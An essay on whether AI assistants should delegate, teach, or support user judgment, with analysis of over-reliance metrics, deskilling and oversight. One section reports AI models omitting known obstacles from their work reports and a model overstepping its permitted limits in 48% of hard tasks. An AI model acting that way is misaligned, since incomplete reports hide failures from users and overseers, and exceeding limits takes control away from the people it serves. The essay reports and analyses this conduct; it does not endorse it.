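# Should AI assistants in everyday products make their users experts? What the choice means for reliance, over-trust and skill

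## What the question is, and how reliance is measured

Software makers now build AI assistants into spreadsheets, photo editors, code editors, search engines and health apps. These assistants are AI systems that answer questions, give advice or carry out tasks for the user. Because users can often get a finished result just by asking in ordinary language, they can now get results in subjects they know little about. Designers therefore have to decide how much of the subject a user should have to know, and whether the product should try to teach it.

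A person who wants to borrow $20,000 at 6% a year and repay it monthly over five years asks a spreadsheet's assistant what the monthly payment would be. The assistant could put $386.66 in the cell. It could instead show the person how to build the formula by dividing the yearly rate by 12 to get 0.5% a month, counting 60 payments, and entering both, with the amount borrowed, into the spreadsheet's payment function. Or it could put $386.66 in the cell and add a quick way to check that the number is about right.

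The filled cell fits the delegation view, which holds that the assistant should do the task and the user need not learn the subject. The walk-through fits the education view, which holds that the assistant should leave the user more able to do the task alone, even if that takes longer today. The answer with a check attached fits the judgment view, which holds that the user needs only enough knowledge to decide when to accept, check or reject the output. The first two kinds of reply already exist in working software. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025) built two assistants for Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One carries out the whole task from a prompt, while the other automates only the trivial or repetitive steps and guides the user through the rest.

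### What "expertise" can mean

People debating whether users should become experts often treat three abilities as one: knowing what to ask for, spotting an error, and doing the task alone.

The borrower has to know what to ask for. A person who leaves out that the 6% is a yearly rate, or that payments are monthly, may get a correct answer to a different question. Khurana and colleagues describe a "vocabulary problem" among newcomers to complicated software, who struggle to find help because they don't know the words for what they want. Assistants that accept plain language greatly reduce this problem, though users still have trouble writing requests that produce what they intended.

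Users need some knowledge to spot an error, and how much depends on the error. If the assistant treats 6% as the monthly rate, it gives a payment of $1,237.51. Most people would notice the mistake, because the payments would total over $74,000 in five years on a $20,000 loan. If it wrongly assumes that each payment falls at the start of the month, it gives $384.73, and hardly anyone would notice the mistake without already knowing that the timing of payments matters.

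Another ability is doing the task alone, which here means building the formula with the assistant switched off. Someone who has seen many loan statements may know at once that $1,237.51 is absurd and still have no idea how to write the formula. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary, makes a similar distinction for dentists between a general understanding of AI, an understanding of its uses in dentistry, and the ability to appraise a particular output against the evidence and one's own reasoning. It treats these as overlapping but not interchangeable. A domain expert, meaning someone who could do the task well without the assistant and recognise subtle errors in it, has all the abilities the borrower might lack. The judgment view depends on people being able to learn to spot errors without learning to do the task.

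### Trust, reliance and skill

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (overreliance) from disuse (neglect or underuse). In 2004 Lee and See reviewed how trust contributes to both in *Trust in automation*. In one of their cases, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

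Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which in this report means acting on the assistant's output. The two often go together, but not always. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) collects similar findings about AI. In one, reliance rose under complexity and uncertainty while trust stayed the same. In another, radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI, but relied on it just as much. A survey in which users say they distrust an assistant is therefore weak evidence about whether they will copy its number into their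 budget.

Over-trust means believing the assistant is more reliable than it is. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the output is to be right. Lee and See add that trust can be too coarse, when people don't distinguish between a system's functions. A borrower who trusts the assistant equally on loan arithmetic and on foreign tax law has this problem, even if their trust is about right on average.

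Over-reliance and under-reliance are the behavioural counterparts. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on people who search for information with chat assistants, uses the common definitions, in which over-reliance is accepting incorrect output and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Automation bias, which is relying on automated recommendations without adequate scrutiny, is one cause of over-reliance. It can be present even when the output is correct, because a person who never checks the output shows the same lack of scrutiny whether or not it contains errors.

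Other terms concern what happens to the user's own abilities. Cognitive offloading is handing mental work to a tool, which is ordinary and often sensible. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* gives diary entries and phone reminders as examples, and cites experiments in which such aids cut memory errors tenfold or more. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that people fall back on their own memory when using the tool takes more time or effort. An assistant that fills in a cell in a second makes offloading about as quick and easy as it can be.

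Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, as when an accountant who once built loan formulas no longer can. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the assistant did the practice tasks, which may have happened to a student who has only ever asked for the answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds mis-skilling, which is learning a faulty method by accepting faulty output.

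To detect any of these, researchers have to measure unaided performance, meaning how well people do once the assistant is gone, and choose the right comparison. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, distinguishes comparing people's current performance with and without the tool from comparing people who practised in different ways, on new problems, after a delay and without the tool. Suppose the borrower gets every loan question right with the assistant and half without it. That gap measures how much the assistant helps today. It doesn't show that the borrower has lost any skill, since they may never have been able to answer more than half on their own.

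### Counting accepted errors

Suppose an assistant produces 100 outputs, 90 right and 10 wrong. The user accepts 88 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong outputs the user accepts, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Under-reliance, the share of right outputs the user rejects, is 2 out of 90, or about 2%.

Whether this user relies on the assistant too much depends on the test. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, notes that researchers have not agreed on a normal rate of acceptance, and lists several tests for excessive reliance. One is whether people accept outputs more often than the system is right. This user accepted 96 outputs and the assistant was right 90 times, so by that test the reliance is excessive. Another is whether people accept wrong outputs more often than right ones. The user accepted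 80% of the wrong outputs and 98% of the right ones, so the reliance is not excessive. A further test depends on what the user would have answered alone, which this count does not include.

Suppose the assistant improves until 99 of every 100 outputs are right, while the user keeps accepting errors at the same rate. Over-reliance stays at 80%, but the expected number of accepted errors falls from 8 to 0.8. Even a user who stopped checking would accept only one. The rate measures how well the user filters errors, but the harm also depends on how many errors there are and how serious each one is. A payment of $384.73 instead of $386.66 throws a budget off by $1.93 a month, while an error of a similar size in a drug dose could be harmless or serious. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers should weigh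 mistakes by the payoff lost.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* against the idea that better models will make overreliance fade, because the remaining errors become more convincing and harder to detect. They may well be right about the rate of overreliance, but it doesn't follow that the damage grows, unless people respond to better assistants by giving them riskier work.

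### Answering first, then seeing the advice

Counting acceptances also confuses reliance with agreement. A borrower who has already worked out $386.66 on paper can accept the same figure from the assistant without relying on it. Similarly, a borrower who makes the start-of-month mistake unaided, then accepts the same mistake from the assistant, would have been wrong even without the assistant.

The usual remedy comes from research on human advice. A participant answers the question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers look only at what participants did when the advice conflicted with their first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found this two-step design in 20 of them.

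The count above can be filled out with invented first answers to show what the design adds:

| First answer alone | Assistant's output | Cases | Final answer follows the assistant | Final answer keeps the person's own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 | (same answer) |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same mistake | 4 | 4 | (same answer) |

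As before, the user accepted 88 right outputs and 8 wrong ones. But bad advice changed a right answer into a wrong one in only 4 of those 8 cases. In the other 4, the assistant repeated a mistake the user had already made. Schemmer and colleagues compute two rates from the cases where the user and the assistant disagreed. The user took right advice in 18 of the 20 cases where their own answer was wrong (90%), and kept a right answer in 2 of the 6 cases where the advice was wrong (33%). The remaining test for excessive reliance compares how often people accept bad advice when they were right with how often they accept good advice when they were wrong. For this user the rates are 67% (4 of 6) and 90%, so by that standard their reliance is not excessive.

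The user would have had 76 right answers alone and has 90 with the assistant. They would also have had 90 by accepting everything the assistant suggested. They overruled it four times, rightly in two cases and wrongly in two, so their judgment did not raise their score. Someone who could always tell when the assistant was wrong would have reached 96.

Guo and colleagues base their definition of over-reliance on this sort of comparison. They define reliance as the probability of going with the AI when the user and the AI disagree (22 of 26 cases here, or 85%), and over-reliance as going with it more often than a rational person with the same information would. If the errors can't be detected from the outputs, a rational person follows the assistant every time, because it is right in 20 of the 26 conflicts, so the user relies on it too little. If a careful reader could detect every error, a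 rational person would follow it only in those 20 cases (77%), so the user relies on it too much. The same behaviour can therefore be over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on whether the errors are detectable. The share of wrong outputs accepted is still the more common measure (Raees and Papangelis found over-reliance rates in 13 of their 22 studies), but a high share does not by itself show that anyone behaved irrationally.

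The two-step design sacrifices some realism. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) chose it in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* partly to get paid participants to engage with the questions, and they warn that showing advice alongside the question can push over-reliance artificially high. But a borrower who opens a spreadsheet and asks the assistant has no first answer either, so the higher figure may be more relevant to that person. The measurements also describe novices far better than experts, because 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or crowd workers.

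Neither design shows why someone accepted an output. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that final results cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. The loan is also an unusually easy case because its answer is one number that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a conversation with an assistant runs over many turns, an answer can be partly right, and some questions have no agreed answer. They suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text the user keeps in the final draft, or whether the user opens the sources.

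### Where the three views part

The views disagree partly about values, such as what an hour of the user's time is worth and whether understanding a loan is good in itself, but much of the disagreement is about facts. Delegation is a reasonable policy if errors are rare or minor and the assistant will be available next time. It looks worse if people accept most of the errors that matter, or lose skills they will need when the assistant fails.

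Educating users does little to prevent errors if experts accept wrong output almost as readily as novices do, whatever its other benefits. It also depends on whether an assistant can teach people who are in the middle of other work well enough that they do better alone afterwards. People who hold the judgment view need evidence that a little knowledge, or a well-placed prompt to check, is enough to catch the errors that matter. Any design that takes more effort to use than a filled cell also has to be one that users will choose over other products.

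## The case for doing the task and asking no expertise of the user

Four independent arguments support filling in the borrower's cell and leaving it at that. One is about what it is rational to believe, one is about how people behave when using software, and two are about what software makers owe their users.

### Depending on experts

Most people take medicines they couldn't test and drive over bridges whose strength they couldn't calculate. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is often rational, and that people who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with worse beliefs.

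Suppose a cardiologist concludes that a patient's irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient hasn't seen the evidence, couldn't have gathered it and might not understand it. Hardwig holds that the patient still has good reason to believe the diagnosis if they have good reason to think the cardiologist does. This reason is odd because it concerns the cardiologist's training and tests rather than the heart. Knowing that the cardiologist has evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the diagnosis, and someone in the chain of trust must have the evidence itself.

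Hardwig thinks it would be absurd if people could rationally believe only what they had evidence for themselves, because the members of a society would then become less rational as it discovered more. Experts also rely on one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig permits people to ask for help, but he also argues that someone who accepts another person as the expert cannot rationally overrule them. A patient who hears conflicting medical opinions, for example, should not read up a little and then make their own diagnosis. This is awkward for the judgment view as well as the education view, because most users would only ever pick up a little knowledge inside a product.

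Hardwig was writing about human experts. The argument extends to the borrower only if the assistant is better at loan arithmetic than the borrower, and the borrower has good reason to believe so. The assistant usually is better by now, but it is harder to establish that the borrower has good reason to believe it.

Even where the argument works, leaving the expertise to the assistant has a drawback. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, warns that accepting such dependence uncritically can open a gap between knowledge and understanding. A borrower who only wants to know whether they can afford the loan may not care about that gap, but one who has to decide next year whether to refinance probably will.

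### Getting something done

In 1987, IBM researchers John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson described the "paradox of the active user". People learning office software skipped the manuals and tutorials and started work, even though studying the software would have saved them time in the long run. Carroll and Rosson attributed this behavior to two biases.

The production bias, the wish to get a result now, leaves people with little motivation to spend time just learning, so they keep using a slow method they know when a better one is available. The assimilation bias is the habit of interpreting new things through what one already knows. For example, someone used to a typewriter may press the space bar to move along a line in a word processor and push the text out of place. The paradox is that both habits are sensible. People open the program because they want results, and they would learn very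 little if they couldn't draw on past experience.

Skipping the lesson is often the right decision, too. If a tutorial takes 20 minutes and saves two minutes per use, it takes ten uses to make up the time. Someone who takes out a loan every few years will never reach ten uses, while someone who builds loan tables every week would reach them in ten weeks but may well skip the tutorial anyway.

Companies now sell assistants to people in this frame of mind. OpenAI advertised its GPT-6 Astra model as able to take on "many time-consuming life tasks". Friedman, in *No, People Don’t Want More AI In Their Life*, is far more sceptical about AI features but agrees that people want software to take over dull tasks and otherwise leave their way of working alone. That is a designer's opinion, not a survey finding, and it limits the argument to tasks people find dull. Plenty of amateur photographers, for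 example, enjoy editing their pictures and would not want an assistant to do it for them.

The paradox explains why lessons fail, but it doesn't show that users are better off without them. Carroll and Rosson themselves looked for designs that work with the biases, such as a simplified word processor that blocked the commands beginners tend to get stuck on. The production bias is also a problem for delegation, because people too hurried to take a tutorial probably won't check the assistant's answer either.

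### Lessons nobody asked for

A design is paternalistic when it overrides what people want in order to benefit them. If the borrower asks for a monthly payment and must finish a lesson before seeing it, the designer has decided how they should spend part of their evening. Even a two-minute lesson, shown to a million people, takes over 33,000 hours of their time.

This argument assumes that users are competent adults who bear the consequences themselves and know what they are giving up. That assumption doesn't hold for a nurse working out a drug dose, because the patient bears the consequences, and a hospital that insists on training is protecting the patient. It also doesn't hold for a student who asks for every answer without noticing that they aren't learning. In its guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic tries to handle such cases by asking whether the person would, on reflection, endorse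 the reliance.

The objection also applies only to lessons that users can't refuse. A small "show me how" link beside the filled cell takes almost none of the borrower's time or attention, so supporters of delegation have no reason to oppose it.

### People who could not become experts

A product that makes people learn before it helps them shuts out those with the most to gain. An accountant who delegates a loan calculation saves a minute, while someone who never learned percentages gets an answer they would otherwise have had to pay for or do without. Teaching can't always supply the missing knowledge. Hardwig recalls a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" and doubts that any amount of effort would be enough to follow the evidence for relativity. Other people have the ability to learn but not the time, or can't read the language of the tutorial.

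These are also the people least able to notice a mistake. The earlier $1,237.51 payment looks absurd only to someone who thinks to multiply it by 60. Still, it's fair to compare the assistant with what these people would have done without it, which may have been to guess or take a salesperson's word. An assistant that is wrong 3% of the time could easily be better than that.

### What stands behind an assistant's answer

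Hardwig's argument applies to assistants only if users have good reasons to think the assistant is right about the matter at hand. For human experts, those reasons come from credentials, liability, reputation and second opinions.

Credentials are informative partly because people with advanced skills also have the basic ones. Anyone who can pass a cardiology exam can also count pills. An assistant's nearest equivalent is its benchmark scores, but these don't generalise in the same way. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on questions that most people find easy, and models capable of advanced mathematics still got some of them wrong. The assimilation bias makes the problem worse, since users expect an assistant that does university physics to be able to count.

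It also matters who issues the credential, and AI companies publish many of their own scores. Fortune (2026) reported that on the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the company's launch post first gave the model's hallucination rate (roughly, how often it makes things up) as 4.2% and later as 2%. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes. Both the original and revised figures show a large improvement between models, but an ordinary user can't tell which set to believe.

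An assistant can't lose a licence or be made to pay damages, as a negligent accountant can, so a company has to answer for the assistant's mistakes. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about bereavement fares. But a borrower who copies a wrong payment figure into a household budget would probably find it much harder to recover anything.

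Reputation is a less stable guide to an assistant than to a person such as a surgeon, because a company can replace the model behind the assistant overnight and keep the name. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (2026) reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* that official scores had gone up, while developers who tried the model complained of instability and more hallucinations.

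Second opinions are the one area where assistants might do better than human experts, because a borrower can ask another assistant the same question in seconds. But different assistants' errors are related. Kelly and colleagues give examples of simple questions that models from several companies fail. An unclear request can also mislead two assistants in the same way, for example if both assume that payments fall at the start of the month. If two assistants were each wrong 3% of the time, they would therefore both be wrong more often than the one question in about 1,100 expected if their errors were unrelated.

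So Hardwig's argument supports delegating a task to an assistant only where someone without a stake in the result has measured how often the assistant is right on that kind of task, and where the user has some way of knowing this. It does not give users a general reason to defer to whatever assistant comes with their spreadsheet.

### How reliable assistants are now

*Humanity's First Exam* has 544 prompts, including one to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the prompts come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

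On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family of prompt variants as passed only if the model was consistently right across the variants and repeated attempts. On that measure the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. With several attempts they could solve every family, so they had the ability but didn't apply it every time.

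Random errors would explain much of a drop like this. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But errors also add up for anyone who delegates a recurring task. Someone who gives this model a task every month has about a 31% chance of at least one error within a year.

The exam overstates how often assistants fail at ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers from the models tested, while only three of the 136 families test general arithmetic. A borrower who types in the loan terms therefore has less to worry about than one who uploads a photo of the agreement.

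However, everyday products don't always run the best models. Kelly and colleagues also report results for 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them built for speed, and the lowest consistency score was 18.6%. Someone using a photo editor seldom knows which model it uses.

Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model in the exam. But according to OpenAI's summary of its own tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra and the cheaper Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, though they did about as well on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle, and adds that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

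These omissions may be a bigger problem for delegation than wrong answers. Suppose someone asks an assistant to total a year's spending from 12 bank statements, and the March file won't open. If the assistant reports this, the user needs no bookkeeping knowledge to find the file and try again. If it totals the other 11 without mentioning the gap, the user has no sign that anything is missing, and an accountant who saw only the total might not notice either. Hardwig allows laypeople to stop deferring to an expert who won't admit a mistake, but they can do so only if they know about the mistake.

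### Fewer errors, and checks that someone else does

Supporters of delegation can reply that models are becoming more reliable. By OpenAI's revised figures, the hallucination rate fell from 9.4% to 2% from one model to the next. OpenAI also tested whether models stay within their permitted limits when a task proves difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, overstepped them in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The company tells users they can delegate to Astra with more confidence.

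The errors that users can see may be falling faster than the ones they can't. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Compagna (2026) tested an older and a newer model on real-world coding tasks for Endor Labs, a software security company. The code worked on 67.6% of tasks with the older model and 82.1% with the newer one, and it passed the security tests on 20.1% and 34.1%. Subtracting the second pair of figures from the first shows that at least 47.5% of the older model's tasks, and at least 48% of the newer one's, ended in code that worked but was insecure. A user with no expertise would see that this code worked and be satisfied.

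The better reply is therefore that someone or something other than the user can do the checking. According to Friedman, users who check the output currently have to skim it, pick out the key points, verify them one by one, check the reasoning, write corrections and then review the new version. If people have to do all that, delegation saves them much less than it seems to.

Software can do part of this work. A spreadsheet could run the loan forward month by month and confirm that the balance reaches zero after 60 payments. With end-of-month payments of $384.73, about $134 would still be owing, so the check would catch an error that hardly any borrower would notice. But this works only if the check uses the right payment dates. If the assistant also wrote the check and again assumed that payments fall at the start of the month, the balance would come out at zero, give or take a few cents,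 and the wrong figure would pass.

A good check therefore needs information that didn't come from the assistant, which another person often already has. An expert employed by the software maker can test a payment function once for all its users, which takes far less effort than teaching them all to test it. The lender knows when the payments fall due and normally states the monthly amount in the loan offer. The borrower can compare that amount with the one in the cell without knowing any loan mathematics, but has to think of doing it.

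## The case for making users more expert

The outside checks that make delegation safe depend on people who understand the task well enough to design those checks and step in when the checks fail. Supporters of the education view doubt that such people will still exist if assistants do all the work. They also want users to be capable for reasons unrelated to errors.

### Someone has to catch the errors

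The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why such people are hard to keep. In the industrial plants and flight decks Bainbridge wrote about, designers often saw the human operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. This left the operator with the tasks they could not automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it went wrong.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly and in few steps, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. An operator who has only watched the controls for years may now perform like the novice, yet has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. Classroom teaching doesn't solve this, because people retain such knowledge by using it and seeing the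 results. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on skills that staff had learned by running the plants by hand, and that later staff would not have those skills.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most operator training. This suggests that users may not need to know less as AI assistants improve.

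The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits this account. According to *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025), ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand and, faced with many warnings at once, put a sound aircraft into a fatal stall. They could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the wings level.

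*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask the user to approve some of them. After enough requests, users approve without reading. Experienced programmers start to assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They want software makers to add deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate reviewers and protect the reviewers' skills.

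Much of this doesn't apply to the borrower. Bainbridge's operators might have had minutes or seconds to act, and she noted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A borrower who doubts a figure can wait until tomorrow and ask the lender. Bainbridge also suggested remedies designed for jobs, such as a short spell of manual control in every shift or practice on a simulator, which would make no sense for someone who takes out a loan every few years. The supervision argument therefore supports making experts of the people who have to step in when a failure would be serious, and keeping them in practice.

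Expertise has limits even for them. Bainbridge pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person checking those decisions has an "impossible task". They can judge whether a result looks acceptable, but not whether each decision was right.

### What a good mentor would do

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, describe a mentor who walks a student through the solution to a coding problem. The student keeps returning with new problems, and the mentor realises that the student is learning to ask for help instead of learning to code. A good mentor would then change how they help, because they care about what the student can do later. Liu and colleagues call current AI systems "short-sighted collaborators", because companies optimise them for instant, complete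 answers and the systems rarely refuse except on safety grounds.

The paper also reports experiments in which people did worse after losing access to an assistant, but those results aren't enough to support comparing an assistant to a mentor. A mentor has taken on the job of making someone more capable, whereas a client who asks an accountant for a tax return every year would be annoyed to get a lesson instead. Whether an assistant should act like a mentor or an accountant depends on what the user wants from it.

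Users may want an assistant both to help them finish their work and to challenge their thinking. In a white paper summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, MIT's Michael Schrage describes a finance chief preparing for an earnings call who, at midnight, wants to clear seventeen open decisions but also wants someone to challenge their assumptions. An assistant normally serves whichever wish produced the prompt. Schrage proposes a written charter, agreed in advance, that sets out which interests the agent serves and which decisions it must refer back. The proposal is theoretical, and it doesn't assume that the long-term wish should always take priority.

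*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and universities, distinguishes guidance that users have authorised from goals that someone else sets for them. Some people may want an assistant that just follows instructions, and others may want one that supports their long-term development. Letting users choose answers much of the complaint about unwanted lessons. If a borrower has turned on a "teach me as we go" setting, it is hardly paternalistic for the assistant to explain a formula later.

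But the designer still has to decide how easily the borrower can turn the setting off. If it takes one click, a tired borrower will probably do it. If it takes more, the product is holding them to what they wanted in January over what they want now. Either way, the mentor argument supports teaching people subjects they have chosen, to whatever level they want, but gives no reason to teach loan arithmetic to someone who has never wanted to learn it.

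### Enfeeblement

Some writers value people's abilities even when they aren't needed to catch errors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told CNN (2023) that people might become too dependent on AI and lose "the incentive to learn and to be capable of anything", which he considered another form of catastrophe. He calls this human enfeeblement. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he imagined people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

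This worry combines a practical claim with an ethical one. The practical claim is that people could lose the knowledge needed to maintain their own civilisation. Preventing that requires only some experts in each essential field. The ethical claim is that people live worse lives if they never become good at anything, even if the machines never break down. That would give everyone a reason to develop some abilities, but a person could learn the violin and still rely on a spreadsheet for loans.

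*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes enfeeblement as the sum of many individually rational choices. When an assistant fills in one cell of a loan table, it does the borrower no noticeable harm, so a designer who considers each feature separately will miss the harm they do together. The paper adds that people who hand over financial planning and career decisions to AI may also lose the ability to recognise bad recommendations. This is a forecast, and it depends on what people do with the time they save, since someone who stops building loan tables might take up something harder.

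Rousse (2026) argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that Russell misidentifies what people stand to lose. Rousse is more worried about the capacity to care, which includes being struck by something that matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and making and keeping promises with others. Suppose a resident who dislikes a planned road asks an assistant to write the objection. The letter may be better than anything the resident could write, but the resident has skipped working out whether the trouble is the noise, the danger to children or the council's failure to consult anyone. Rousse would prefer an assistant that helps people express their concerns themselves.

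By this standard the borrower can safely delegate the monthly payment, though perhaps not the decision to spend five years in debt. The argument supports a general competence that everyone needs, but not domain expertise. Rousse offers no evidence that people who delegate their letters come to care less, and people have long used solicitors and greetings cards without obvious harm of this kind.

### Tools that work best in skilled hands

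The economist David Autor (2024) argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that expertise has practical value because tools usually extend it instead of replacing it. A nail gun, for example, saves a roofer time but can badly injure a hobbyist. Similarly, an amateur might follow an online video to replace an old fuse box, then discover that their own box differs from the one shown. An electrician could adapt the instructions, but the amateur risks a shock or a fire.

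Autor thinks AI users need "foundational" expertise, though much less than an elite professional has. His example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the US nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor argues that with AI support, more people with solid but partial training could make decisions that only doctors, lawyers or engineers make now.

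In the experiments that Autor cites, the less skilled workers gained most from AI, which complicates the idea that expertise makes the tool productive. The weakest writers using ChatGPT did about as well as the median writer without it, and new customer service agents with an AI tool reached the level of experienced agents in three months instead of ten. These workers were all working in their own field, so they may have had the foundation Autor has in mind, but more expertise beyond that did not bring larger gains.

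Autor and Manyika distinguish automation tools from collaboration tools. Automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic transmissions, replace the user's skill, so they have to work almost every time. Collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes and chain saws, need a skilled user, who can make up for their limitations. A heads-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight, is a collaboration tool. The pilot keeps flying, stays in practice and already has both hands on the controls if the display fails. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots use these displays than when they use automatic landing.

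Autor and Manyika argue that an AI system can automate a task or collaborate with a person on it, but not both at once, and that a tool built to automate a job makes a poor collaborator when it falls short. Their example is CheXpert, which reads chest scans. It outperformed about two-thirds of the radiologists in one study, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They often overrode its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. These users were experts in radiology but did not know when to rely on the tool, which suggests that expertise in the subject is not enough.

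Autor and Manyika accept that nobody should have to "collaborate" with a car's transmission, and more and more tasks are like that. London cab drivers spent years memorising the city's streets before navigation apps could do the job. In 2024 Autor could still describe AI as untrustworthy with facts and numbers, but current assistants handle a standard loan calculation well enough to make it more like changing gear. The argument therefore supports foundational training for people who use AI in consequential work, until the software can do that work nearly flawlessly alone.

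### An assistant that questions the user

Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research argues in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) that AI could act as a "provocateur" that criticises the user's work and asks questions instead of producing the work itself.

Sarkar's example is a history professor who asks Bing's chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. It replies that, by general consensus, Jefferson was a complex and contradictory figure who championed democracy and owned hundreds of slaves. The reply is accurate, but a historian would want to know who put this account together, from which sources, and how other accounts differ. Sarkar suggests that the assistant could have included such questions with its answer, or drawn a map of the evidence for and against its claims.

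Sarkar also wants spreadsheets to help users state the assumptions behind their formulas. For the borrower, a line under the wrong figure of $384.73 could read, "This assumes you pay at the start of each month. Does your loan agreement say so?" The borrower could then catch the error by looking at the agreement. However, the assistant's questions may repeat the mistake in its calculation, as may any checks it writes itself.

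The evidence for this design comes mostly from education. Sarkar cites research in which software that periodically asked students critical questions lastingly improved their reading comprehension, but warns that such results may not carry over to professional work. Sarkar also admits that constant criticism would frustrate users, and leaves open how many questions an assistant should ask and how often. The proposal supports some competence in reasoning for everyone, and it fits the judgment view at least as well as the education view, since a person can answer the question about payment dates without being able to build the formula.

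### The common stock of knowledge

A person who relies on an assistant may also affect people who don't. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which everyone chooses sensibly but the community still ends up knowing less.

In the model, good decisions need general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as when one will need the money. Knowledge of the situation is useless without general knowledge. People acquire both through the same effort, which also adds a little to what the community knows. For instance, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own system and may also post the solution for others. The programmer does all the work but gets almost none of the public benefit. If an AI agent gives people good advice about their own situations, they have less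 reason to make the effort, so they contribute less to public knowledge.

Let X be the community's stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely it knows the relevant facts, and let C be what people's efforts add in one period. The stock in the next period is then

X′ = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (X + C))

where Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less useful. To take invented numbers, suppose Σ² is 1. If C stays at 1, X settles at about 0.62. If people respond to good AI advice by halving their efforts, so that C is 0.5, X settles at 0.50. That is a loss of about a fifth, which is far from a collapse.

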